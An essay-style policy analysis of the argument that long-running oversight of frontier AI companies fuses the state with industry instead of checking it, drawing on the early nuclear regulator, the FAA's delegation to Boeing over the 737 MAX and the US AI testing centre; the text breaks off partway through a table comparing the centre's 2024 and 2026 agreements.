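# State–industry fusion as an objection to frontier AI regulation

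## The claim that regulation checks AI companies, and the fusion objection to it

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on these models, and officials in Washington and London test some of them before release.

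People who want more of this regulation usually give two reasons. The first is safety, since a very capable model could help someone build a weapon, or could act in ways its makers did not intend. The second is political, since the companies are already powerful and regulation would give the public some control over them. Critics who raise the fusion objection dispute the political reason. They argue that a government that oversees AI companies for years becomes their partner, because it needs their models, engineers and goodwill, and they need its contracts and approval. Fusion, in this sense, is a mutual dependence of state and company that gives both more power over everyone else and removes their reasons to oppose each other.

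### The advocates' claim

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, made the political case for regulation in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024. He asked whether company chief executives or democratically elected governments should decide when a model has become too dangerous to publish, and he thought the answer should be obvious to anyone who believes in democracy.

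Bengio's reasons are economic. Companies pursue profit, which sometimes conflicts with public safety, as it did with fossil fuels and the climate, and with the drug industry and thalidomide. Most of the harm from a recklessly built model would fall on outsiders, so its maker has too little reason to prevent it. Few organisations will be able to afford to train the most advanced models, which gives those few what Bengio calls "immense power". In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI regulation*, he said that power must be "under check" and that nobody can rely on every company to do the right thing.

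Good evidence supports the premise that the companies are powerful. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, finds that private firms now decide for themselves what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards, and when to release it. Industry money also reaches elections. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic together spent more than $15 million in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored New York's law on frontier models. Bores (2026) wrote in *The Nation* that the race would test whether Americans get any say in how AI develops. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, puts the industry's political spending at more than $185 million and thinks its purpose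 is to keep government from acting. The Manhattan race fits that description only in part, since groups tied to AI companies funded both sides, and those backed by Anthropic defended the candidate who wanted rules.

The advocates' answer is binding law and an enforcement body that acts as a check. To be a check, the body must be able to find out what a powerful actor does, refuse it something it wants, and survive having refused. An agency fails the first requirement if it sees only a company's own summaries, and the second if it can only advise. It fails the third if it loses its budget, its access or its director after refusing, and whoever comes next will know this.

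### The objection in four premises

Critics mostly state the fusion objection in a phrase. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Overseeing frontier models takes continuing access to models, information and staff that the companies hold.
2. The state that oversees the companies also wants their products and their success.
3. These two dependences give regulator and company common interests.
4. A body with those interests does not oppose the company, so it is no check, and the two together are stronger than either alone.

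If all four hold, continuing oversight adds to the concentration of power that its supporters hoped to limit.

The need for access has the most support, some of it from advocates of regulation. The Logic reports that Bengio thinks regulators lack the expertise to evaluate and police the most advanced models. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), which argues against technology-specific legislation, cites work on why agencies short of legal authority, expertise and money have to turn to experts in the industry they regulate. Companies also choose how much to reveal. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, for which OpenAI withheld the size, hardware, training data and training method. The doubtful word in the premise is "continuing", because not all regulation needs constant cooperation. Testing every new model before release does, but a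 duty to publish a safety plan, with a fine for breaking it, needs much less. The objection is much weaker against such arm's-length regulation, which works through published legal duties and penalties and depends little on the company's goodwill.

In the United States, at least, there is little dispute that the government wants AI companies to succeed. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, traces this attitude to the last months of the Biden administration, when the national security adviser Jake Sullivan presented government as an enabler of frontier AI companies. The Trump administration then made it the main message. Companies have also asked for government support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a security partnership in which the same federal agencies would assess powerful systems and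 supply classified intelligence about threats.

Governments would depend on AI companies even without regulation. A government that passed no AI law would still buy models for its army and tax office, and would still want its own companies to beat foreign ones. People who raise the fusion objection therefore have to show what oversight adds to this dependence, a comparison missing from much of the public argument.

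Economists have older evidence of how dependence turns into common interest. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 about the commissions that regulate public utilities. Kahn argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is under constant pressure to protect the health of the companies in it, and comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". This requires no bribery. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air routes and fares. He judged it beyond reform and helped to abolish it. The commissions he wrote about, however, had to keep a service running. An AI safety agency has less reason to protect companies if nobody blames it when a model is late. It gains that reason if legislators give it a dual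 mandate to promote the industry as well as regulate it.

The objection's weakest step is the one from common interests to no opposition. An official and an executive may both want a company to prosper and still disagree sharply about whether it should release a given model this month. Shared interests make the official less likely to refuse a release, and how much less likely depends on what would be lost by refusing.

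### How access can buy silence: an illustration

Model-access agreements let government agencies test a company's AI models, often before release. Suppose a company can end its agreement whenever it likes, and the agency's tests produce a damaging finding.

Publishing it brings the agency a one-time gain of *b*, in public safety, reputation or both. With probability *q* the company then withdraws access for good. Access is worth *v* to the agency in every later round of testing, and the agency discounts each round further into the future by a factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. The expected loss from publishing is

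*q* · (*v*δ + *v*δ² + *v*δ³ + …) = *q* · *v* · δ/(1−δ),

so the agency publishes only if *b* > *q* · *v* · δ/(1−δ).

If *b* = 3, *v* = 1 and δ = 0.8, future access is worth 4. When withdrawal is certain (*q* = 1), the agency stays silent because publishing would bring a benefit of 3 and a loss of 4. When *q* = 0.5, the expected loss falls to 2, so the agency publishes. The benefit and expected loss are equal at *q* = 0.75. Where a law guarantees access, *q* is 0 and the agency publishes whenever publishing does any good.

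Patience makes the problem worse. An agency with δ = 0.5 values future access at only 1, so it publishes even when it is sure to lose that access. An agency that plans for the long run, as people usually want a regulator to do, keeps quiet. It may still be acting in good faith, since part of *v* may be real public benefit if the testers privately get flaws repaired that they would otherwise never see. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that American scrutiny of frontier models has been voluntary and its benchmarking classified. Under such conditions, outsiders have trouble telling whether a silent agency is withholding findings or found no flaws.

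The example leaves out what the company would lose by walking away. If it values the government's threat intelligence or its good name with ministers, it will hesitate to leave, and *q* falls. The example also shows that the legal remedy is limited, because guaranteed access removes only the fear of losing access. If a minister wants the company to succeed and would dismiss the agency's head over a bad headline, *b* may be negative, and then the agency stays silent even if it has a strong right to test.

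### Capture, nationalisation and informal pressure

People often use "fusion" and "regulatory capture" for the same complaint. Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. In the classic statement of the idea, which Dickinson cites, George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and the rules work mainly for its benefit. The usual explanation, from the economist Mancur Olson, is that a few companies gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while its costs are spread so thinly over the public that hardly anyone organises against it.

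Regulatory capture benefits the industry at the expense of the government's purpose, whereas fusion also benefits the government, which gains models, intelligence and an advantage over rival states. Reformers can treat capture by keeping the industry's influence out of the agency, but they cannot treat fusion that way because the government also wants it.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss distinguish strong from weak capture, a distinction that the fusion objection needs and mostly lacks. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or with an entirely new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than without it. Carpenter and Moss count influence as capture only if the industry intends the result. Fusion doesn't require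 that intent, but the question of degree still applies to it. A regulator close to the companies might approve nine doubtful releases and stop the tenth, the worst one. To conclude that a country should not regulate, a critic has to show damage on the scale of strong capture, not just a friendly relationship between regulator and company.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a charge of capture, accusing the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of frightening people to get favourable rules. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the fear was sincere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the general charge in August 2026, in a post described by Jeremy Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He said the company favours rules that exempt smaller firms,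 and that whether regulation entrenches big companies or restrains them depends on its content. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of capture but a weaker one to the fusion objection, because exempting small firms leaves the government dealing closely with the three or four largest.

Nationalisation concerns who owns the company. R Street distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, which is outright state ownership, from a "soft" form, in which the state holds shares or takes some of the profits. Fusion can exist without the state holding any shares, though critics expect that public shareholdings like those Sanders and Trump both floated in June 2026 would speed it up.

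Informal pressure is a separate case, in which officials use threats to get what no law lets them order. In R Street's example, the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their news coverage. The broadcaster and the official want opposite things, though the broadcaster may give way. This pressure becomes fusion only if the company starts to receive something in return and complies willingly.

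### Fusion among the relations of state and company

Singh and Reuel object to accounts that treat the relationship between states and AI companies as zero-sum. They sort the actions that states and companies take toward each other into four directions, with one case for each. This sorting offers a way to place fusion among those actions.

| Direction | Singh and Reuel's case | Place in fusion |
|---|---|---|
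| Company weakens state | Russian use of Meta's platforms to interfere in US elections | Fades |
| State weakens company | The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act | Fades; a check would act here |
| Company strengthens state | DeepSeek's models in Chinese government services and surveillance | Present |
| State strengthens company | Deregulation in Trump's second term, and support for the Stargate data centres | Present |

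Fusion means that both strengthening directions operate at once between the same government and the same companies, while the weakening ones fade. Each of the four cases illustrates only one direction, so none shows fusion by itself.

That a company strengthens a state, however, is weak evidence that the two have fused. Singh and Reuel count compliance with regulation as strengthening the state, since obedience confirms the state's authority. A company that obeys a severe law therefore appears in two rows of the table, as strengthening the state and as weakened by it, and the law may be restraining it very well. The telling sign of fusion is that the state can no longer weaken the company. The framework also defines power as what the state and the company can do to each other, so it leaves out the public, over whom a fused state and company would hold power. It covers only immediate effects,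 too. Singh and Reuel concede that a company's help with surveillance may strengthen a government at first but later leave it dependent on the technology.

### Who makes the objection

The phrase "corporate-government fusion" comes from Sacks's response on 5 June 2026 to Sanders's bill for 50 per cent public ownership of the largest AI companies. "Nationalization of AI will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward," he wrote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He also argued that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, watch the population and make benefits depend on approved behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sacks had left his White House post by then but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. *AI Villains and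 the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) reports that Craft Ventures, which he co-founded, has invested in AI and in the defence contractor Anduril.

Sacks was writing about ownership, but R Street quotes him extending the warning by telling fellow conservatives to think harder about the regulations they were considering. Jeremy Kahn recounts that in August Sacks attacked the idea of any AI agency as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He mostly complained about queues for approval and competition with China. Only his closing remark, that AI is "too powerful to centralize", is part of the fusion objection.

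Others on the American right had already made similar claims. Reason's *The Post-Liberal Authoritarians Want You To Forget That Private Companies Have Rights* (2023) quotes a speech in which J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, said that public and private sectors in America were "all fused together" against the people he represented. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, repeats the investor Marc Andreessen's allegation that the Biden administration meant to limit the AI industry to two or three companies under tight federal control.

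Libertarians make a more thorough version of the objection. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, Clyde Wayne Crews calls the problem the "entanglement" of business and government, in which he includes research subsidies, standards boards, public test facilities and government purchases as well as regulation. He would forbid the federal government to subsidise or direct AI, cut back its own use of the technology, and leave risk to insurers, contracts and competition. This at least follows from the premises, because if government demand for the companies' products is half the problem, abolishing the regulator leaves that half in place.

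The AI Now Institute, writing from the left, reaches a similar diagnosis but proposes the opposite remedy. It found in 2025 that concern about catastrophic risk had strengthened the government's ties with the industry, because most of the resulting work was voluntary and led by companies. The American and British safety institutes, for example, had drawn up testing standards with Anthropic and the data company Scale AI. Yet when a California bill, SB 1047, proposed binding duties for the largest developers, much of the industry fought it and the governor vetoed it. The contrast suggests that companies, at least, see binding rules as different from partnership with the government. AI Now therefore wants a "zero-trust" policy agenda and organised pressure from workers and communities. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that democratic states protect private economic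 power by design, so expecting them to check AI companies is "simply delusional". If so, it is hard to explain why the industry spends money to oppose regulation.

The premises alone do not settle whether a country should regulate less or from a greater distance. The two sides hold further beliefs about power: Sacks and Crews think private competition disperses it, while AI Now thinks unregulated companies would concentrate it.

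### Embedded autonomy

The sociologist Peter Evans developed the main theory of how a state can stay close to industry without losing its independence. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), he compared how governments in Brazil, India and South Korea had tried to build computer industries. He argued that the most successful had officials who were both embedded and autonomous. Embedded officials had regular working ties with companies, through which they learned what firms could do and bargained over what they should do. Without those ties, he argued, they would not know enough to act. Their autonomy came from winning their posts by merit, expecting long careers in the service and caring about their colleagues' opinion, which made it hard for companies to buy them or win them over. Evans thought that officials who had ties to companies but lacked this autonomy would end up serving the firms.

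If Evans is right, the state and industry can share interests and still oppose each other, so a critic has to look at how a particular agency hires, pays and protects its staff. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for dividing power over AI, suggests two measures that would support autonomy in Evans's sense. Oversight bodies would have the power to subpoena evidence, and publicly owned AI infrastructure would give the state some capability of its own. Bengio's suggestion that companies submit to independent auditors or insurers would move some of the close contact with companies outside government, though the auditors would need access too.

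Evans's evidence applies only partly to AI regulation. The officials he studied were promoting an industry, so they succeeded when it grew, whereas a safety regulator sometimes succeeds by stopping something. Evans also expected success to weaken the arrangement, because firms that have grown large with the state's help need the state less. The leading AI companies, or the corporations behind them, were already large when governments began hiring people to oversee them.

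## Two older regulators tied to their industries, in nuclear power and aviation

The United States has regulated dangerous technologies in close contact with their makers before. From 1954 to 1974, a single federal agency both promoted nuclear power and licensed its reactors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records that researchers who design rules for AI often treat the nuclear and aviation regulators as possible blueprints. The nuclear agency became tied to its industry because Congress had made the industry's growth part of its job, while the FAA came to depend on Boeing because the company had the engineers it needed.

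### Promotion and safety in one agency

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly over nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. In 1954 it opened the field to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging a commercial nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards. Rivalry with other countries influenced this decision more than any shortage of electricity did. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, quotes a commissioner who warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win.

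The companies hesitated because reactors cost far more than coal plants and were unlikely to make a quick profit. The AEC offered them research in its own laboratories, subsidies, and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. It was also under pressure from Congress, where two Democrats proposed a bill in 1956 to make it build six reactors of its own. The bill narrowly failed. An agency in that position has a strong reason to keep its rules light. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, thought in 1955 that the "great hazard" was "unnecessary regulation", which might stop the technology before it could develop.

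The AEC licensed plants in two steps. It granted a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that a company could build and run the plant safely on the chosen site. It granted an operating licence once the finished plant met every safety requirement. Companies could therefore start building while safety questions were still open, and had spent most of the money for a plant by the time the AEC decided whether it could operate.

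In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complicated design than the usual water-cooled kind, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts found too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, while the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he had accepted an invitation to the ground-breaking. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its own oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it secret. In August the commissioners approved the permit three to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily have done so, but he feared that waiting "might delay a very important program". After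 the reactor reached full power, a cooling fault melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, according to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*.

In Walker and Wellock's account, the commissioners were not careless about safety, but promoting nuclear power seemed more urgent to them, though not more important. A reactor under construction was a visible success, while a safety question was a matter of judgement that officials could expect somebody to settle later. The dual mandate therefore did harm by leading conscientious people to deal with promotion before safety, and replacing those people would not have fixed the problem.

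Staff of the congressional oversight committee studied at the time whether to move safety regulation to a separate agency. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted that enough qualified people would take purely regulatory jobs. Congress instead made the expert panel a statutory body, made its reports public and required hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it badly wanted, which would have the government insure each reactor for $500 million beyond the $60 million that private insurers offered.

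### The emergency cooling tests

Utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the licensing and inspection caseload of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. The new reactors were also much larger, so more heat remained in the fuel after a shutdown. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that if a reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling failed too, melted fuel might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that engineers had very little experience with. The AEC had planned a reactor to test these systems, but it moved money from that project to the fast breeder reactor, over the complaints of its regulatory staff.

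In preliminary tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers electrically heated a model core nine inches long (a real one measured 144 inches), let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the emergency coolant ran out through the break without reaching the core. The result cast doubt on reactors' emergency cooling systems, but the model differed from a working reactor in too many ways to prove them faulty.

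The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and withheld them even from its oversight committee in Congress. Utilities short of power were demanding faster licences, the chairman was asking President Nixon to back the fast breeder, and opponents were contesting several new plants. The AEC did respond to the danger. In June 1971 it published interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power. But once news of the tests came out, critics called for a halt to licensing, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts about the rules. The hearings that followed took 135 days and led to small but important changes.

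The AEC ran these tests itself, so no company could have punished it by withdrawing access. It kept quiet because publication threatened a programme it wanted to succeed.

Other disputes further weakened trust in the AEC. It declined to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants released into rivers, saying its powers covered only radiation. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". That October its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told a meeting of industrial groups not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles".

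### Whether the split produced an independent regulator

*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC on 11 October 1974 and that its two successors began work the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and promotion went to a research administration that later became part of the Department of Energy. Critics of the dual mandate had wanted this split for years. It also had the backing of Nixon, who had asked Congress after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 for an agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster.

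Four years later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A presidential commission found that the NRC had put licensing ahead of safety and had kept "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". The new agency had taken over the AEC's regulatory staff along with its work. The finding fits Evans's view that an agency's independence depends on its officials and their careers. Congress had left both much as they were.

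The NRC then became stricter. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, issued no new operating licences until February 1980, and imposed eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation promotes energy innovation, devote much of their history to the industry's complaints about this. In a 1994 study that utilities paid for, 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. In 1997 Congress's auditors made the opposite complaint, that the NRC had tolerated declining performance at some plants. Both complaints may have been fair, because the NRC's own inspector general found that year that strict enforcement of every rule had drawn attention to matters of little importance for safety.

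On balance, the NRC of the 1980s was a working check on plant operators. It found out what they did, refused them things they wanted and survived. Its job was also easier than the AEC's had been, because utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so strict regulation delayed less new construction than it would have in 1967.

Pressure on the NRC returned when the government again wanted new reactors. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to include the benefits of nuclear energy in its mission statement. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, and in June he dismissed Commissioner Chris Hanson. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* records that no president had done this before. Whatever his reason, the remaining commissioners know that they could be dismissed too. The 1974 split relieved the safety agency of promoting nuclear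 power, but the White House and Congress could still promote it.

### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

An airliner has too many parts and systems for government engineers to examine them all. The FAA therefore delegates much of the work to manufacturers, in roughly these steps:

1. The FAA sets safety standards, and the manufacturer applies for a certificate for its design. The 737 MAX needed only an amended certificate, as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967.
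2. The FAA decides which checks to do itself and which to delegate. It looks harder at systems classed as safety-critical.
3. The manufacturer gives the delegated checks to "authorized representatives". These are its own employees, who act for the FAA when they judge whether a design meets the agency's requirements.
4. FAA staff supervise the representatives. World of Aviation reports that the office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees.
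5. The FAA issues the certificate, relying on its own checks and on those of the representatives.

The FAA delegated more certification work over the years, until Boeing was certifying 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts itself, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of how much judgement the FAA had given away, since one piece of software mattered more than thousands of brackets. Delegation makes sense because the people who design an aircraft know it best, but the FAA may learn about a delegated system only what the company's employees choose to pass on.

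### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX's software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

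The FAA knew about MCAS but missed much of what made the software dangerous. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew of the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though no rule required Boeing to share the result.

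In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the representatives agreed to the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

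In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software forced the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The 737 MAX stayed in service, and on 10 March 2019 the same sequence brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March. Their regulators had less reason to protect Boeing, and their independence from the FAA allowed them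 to protect passengers before it acted.

### What the inquiries found and what Congress changed

The House committee called the FAA's conduct "regulatory capture". It described managers who overruled the agency's engineers and sided with Boeing, in one case over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure". In a later draft survey inside the FAA, 49 per cent of employees who responded did not expect anyone to act on safety concerns.

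The Transportation Department's inspector general was less critical in 2021. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the auditors concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This finding is in some ways more disturbing, because if the officials broke no rules, honest officials in the same posts might have approved the aircraft too.

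Boeing's influence over the FAA continued after it became public. The Senate Commerce Committee found that during the tests to return the 737 MAX to service, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator trials of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* summarises the act as limiting manufacturers' certification of their own safety-critical systems and strengthening protection for whistleblowers. The act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Congress still allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers. Two months after the law passed, the inspector general's view was that "much work remains", as quoted by Gates (2021) in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight,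 urges further reform*.

Boeing's case is closer to capture than to fusion. The government got certification work done without paying for it, but it gained little power over anyone else. The AEC is closer to fusion, because the state wanted prestige and an advantage over the Soviet Union from the nuclear industry, which wanted subsidies and insurance from the state.

### Aviation's safety record

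Commercial flying nevertheless became very safe while regulators and industry worked this closely. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights worldwide in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of more than a third in the accident rate. In 2025 there were 51 accidents of all kinds in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board.

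These figures count against the fusion objection's inference that a regulator who shares an industry's interests won't oppose it. A crash is public, investigators can usually find its cause, and it badly hurts the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. All three therefore have an interest in safety, so an official who wants the industry to do well still has good reason to be strict with it.

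Cooperation also gives regulators more information. Since 1976 American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A regulator that relied only on fines would hear of fewer near misses. But reporting depends on more than trust. *Beyond Training* (2026) stresses that aviation keeps operators, regulators and accident investigators separate, and argues that without this separation companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in aviation safety comes from reporting, because aircraft, navigation and training improved over the same years.

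The safety record supports delegated certification less than it appears to. IATA's two periods leave out 2017 to 2020, when both 737 MAX crashes happened. Adding two crashes would barely change a worldwide average, so such an average is of little use in judging whether the FAA should have approved a particular aircraft. The most common accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, landing-gear failures, runway excursions and damage on the ground, most of which have more to do with flying, maintenance and airports than with certification. American airlines are not unusually safe either. Over five years, North American carriers had 1.33 accidents per million flights, against 1.11 for European carriers and 0.18 for those of North Asia.

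### What carries over to AI

The AEC's early position is the closer match for AI. The technology was too new for anyone to write general standards, so the AEC judged each reactor case by case, while the government feared losing a race to a rival power. Officials with so much discretion and reason to hurry can postpone resolving their doubts without breaking any rule.

The problem of expertise carries over most directly from aviation to AI, since the bodies that test AI models also need the companies' help. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors who lack their own technical knowledge risk becoming "rubber stamps". An AI company may have internal test results that outsiders do not know to ask for, as Boeing did with the ten-second result from its simulator.

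Aviation and nuclear regulation start from a different legal position than AI regulation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that the FAA must approve a test flight of a new aircraft, and the NRC must approve a test reactor before anyone builds it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that aviation regulators presume a design unsafe until its maker shows otherwise, whereas AI systems are usually presumed safe until someone shows they are not. The FAA approved a dangerous aircraft even though it had the legal power to refuse. An AI agency that can only advise is in an even weaker position, whatever its relations with the companies.

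The largest difference is in how failures are discovered. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year in a few standard types of aircraft, so design faults tend to become apparent, and a regulator can ground the fleet within a day. AI developers release far fewer models, each unlike the last, and harm from a model may be scattered among many users and hard to trace. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that AI's risks may spread further and faster than those of aviation and nuclear power, and that the damage may be harder to repair. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose files it has published for anyone to copy. When nobody can trace a harm to the company that made the model, the company loses little, and the shared interest in safety that served aviation well is missing.

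*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses the 737 MAX to argue that governments come under intense pressure to hand regulatory duties to the companies they regulate. It proposes giving those duties to independent private regulators, with companies bearing at least part of the cost and government overseeing the regulators. The inspectors would then no longer work for the developer, but a private regulator that wants to keep a company's business may still be lenient. Government would also need enough capable staff to detect leniency, and the FAA had 47 people to do so at Boeing.

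## The US government's AI testing centre

The US government tests frontier models through a small office in the Commerce Department that, unlike the FAA, has no power to keep a product from the public. The office opened as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It has always belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the non-regulatory federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

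### From safety institute to industry's point of contact

The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation*, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented them as a way to advance "the science of AI safety". The companies also had another reason to welcome them, because California's governor was about to decide whether to sign SB 1047. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that OpenAI had written to Californian lawmakers with its concerns about the bill. When the federal agreement came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level". Breaking the Californian law would have carried penalties, unlike breaking a voluntary memorandum.

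Trump's return to office put the institute's future in doubt. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported on planned layoffs, which Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said would deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. The institute survived with a new name and new instructions. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and compare American systems with those of rival countries. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies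 by foreign governments".

The duty to resist foreign rules gives the centre something close to the dual mandate of the old Atomic Energy Commission, though the centre regulates nobody. It looks for flaws in American models, but it now also has to argue abroad that their makers need fewer rules, and a damaging finding would help its opponents in that argument. The government is also a customer of AI companies, and NIST lists an agreement under which the centre helps to evaluate AI products when federal agencies buy them.

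The new instructions seem to have changed the centre's daily work less than its stated purpose. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that it had kept testing models as it did under Biden. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and might put that before safety.

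### The terms of the agreements

A company that joins signs an agreement with the centre. In 2024 these agreements were memoranda of understanding. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the two older ones. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the renegotiated terms reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Readers can see the differences by comparing the 2024 announcement with NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

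| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as the first two |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
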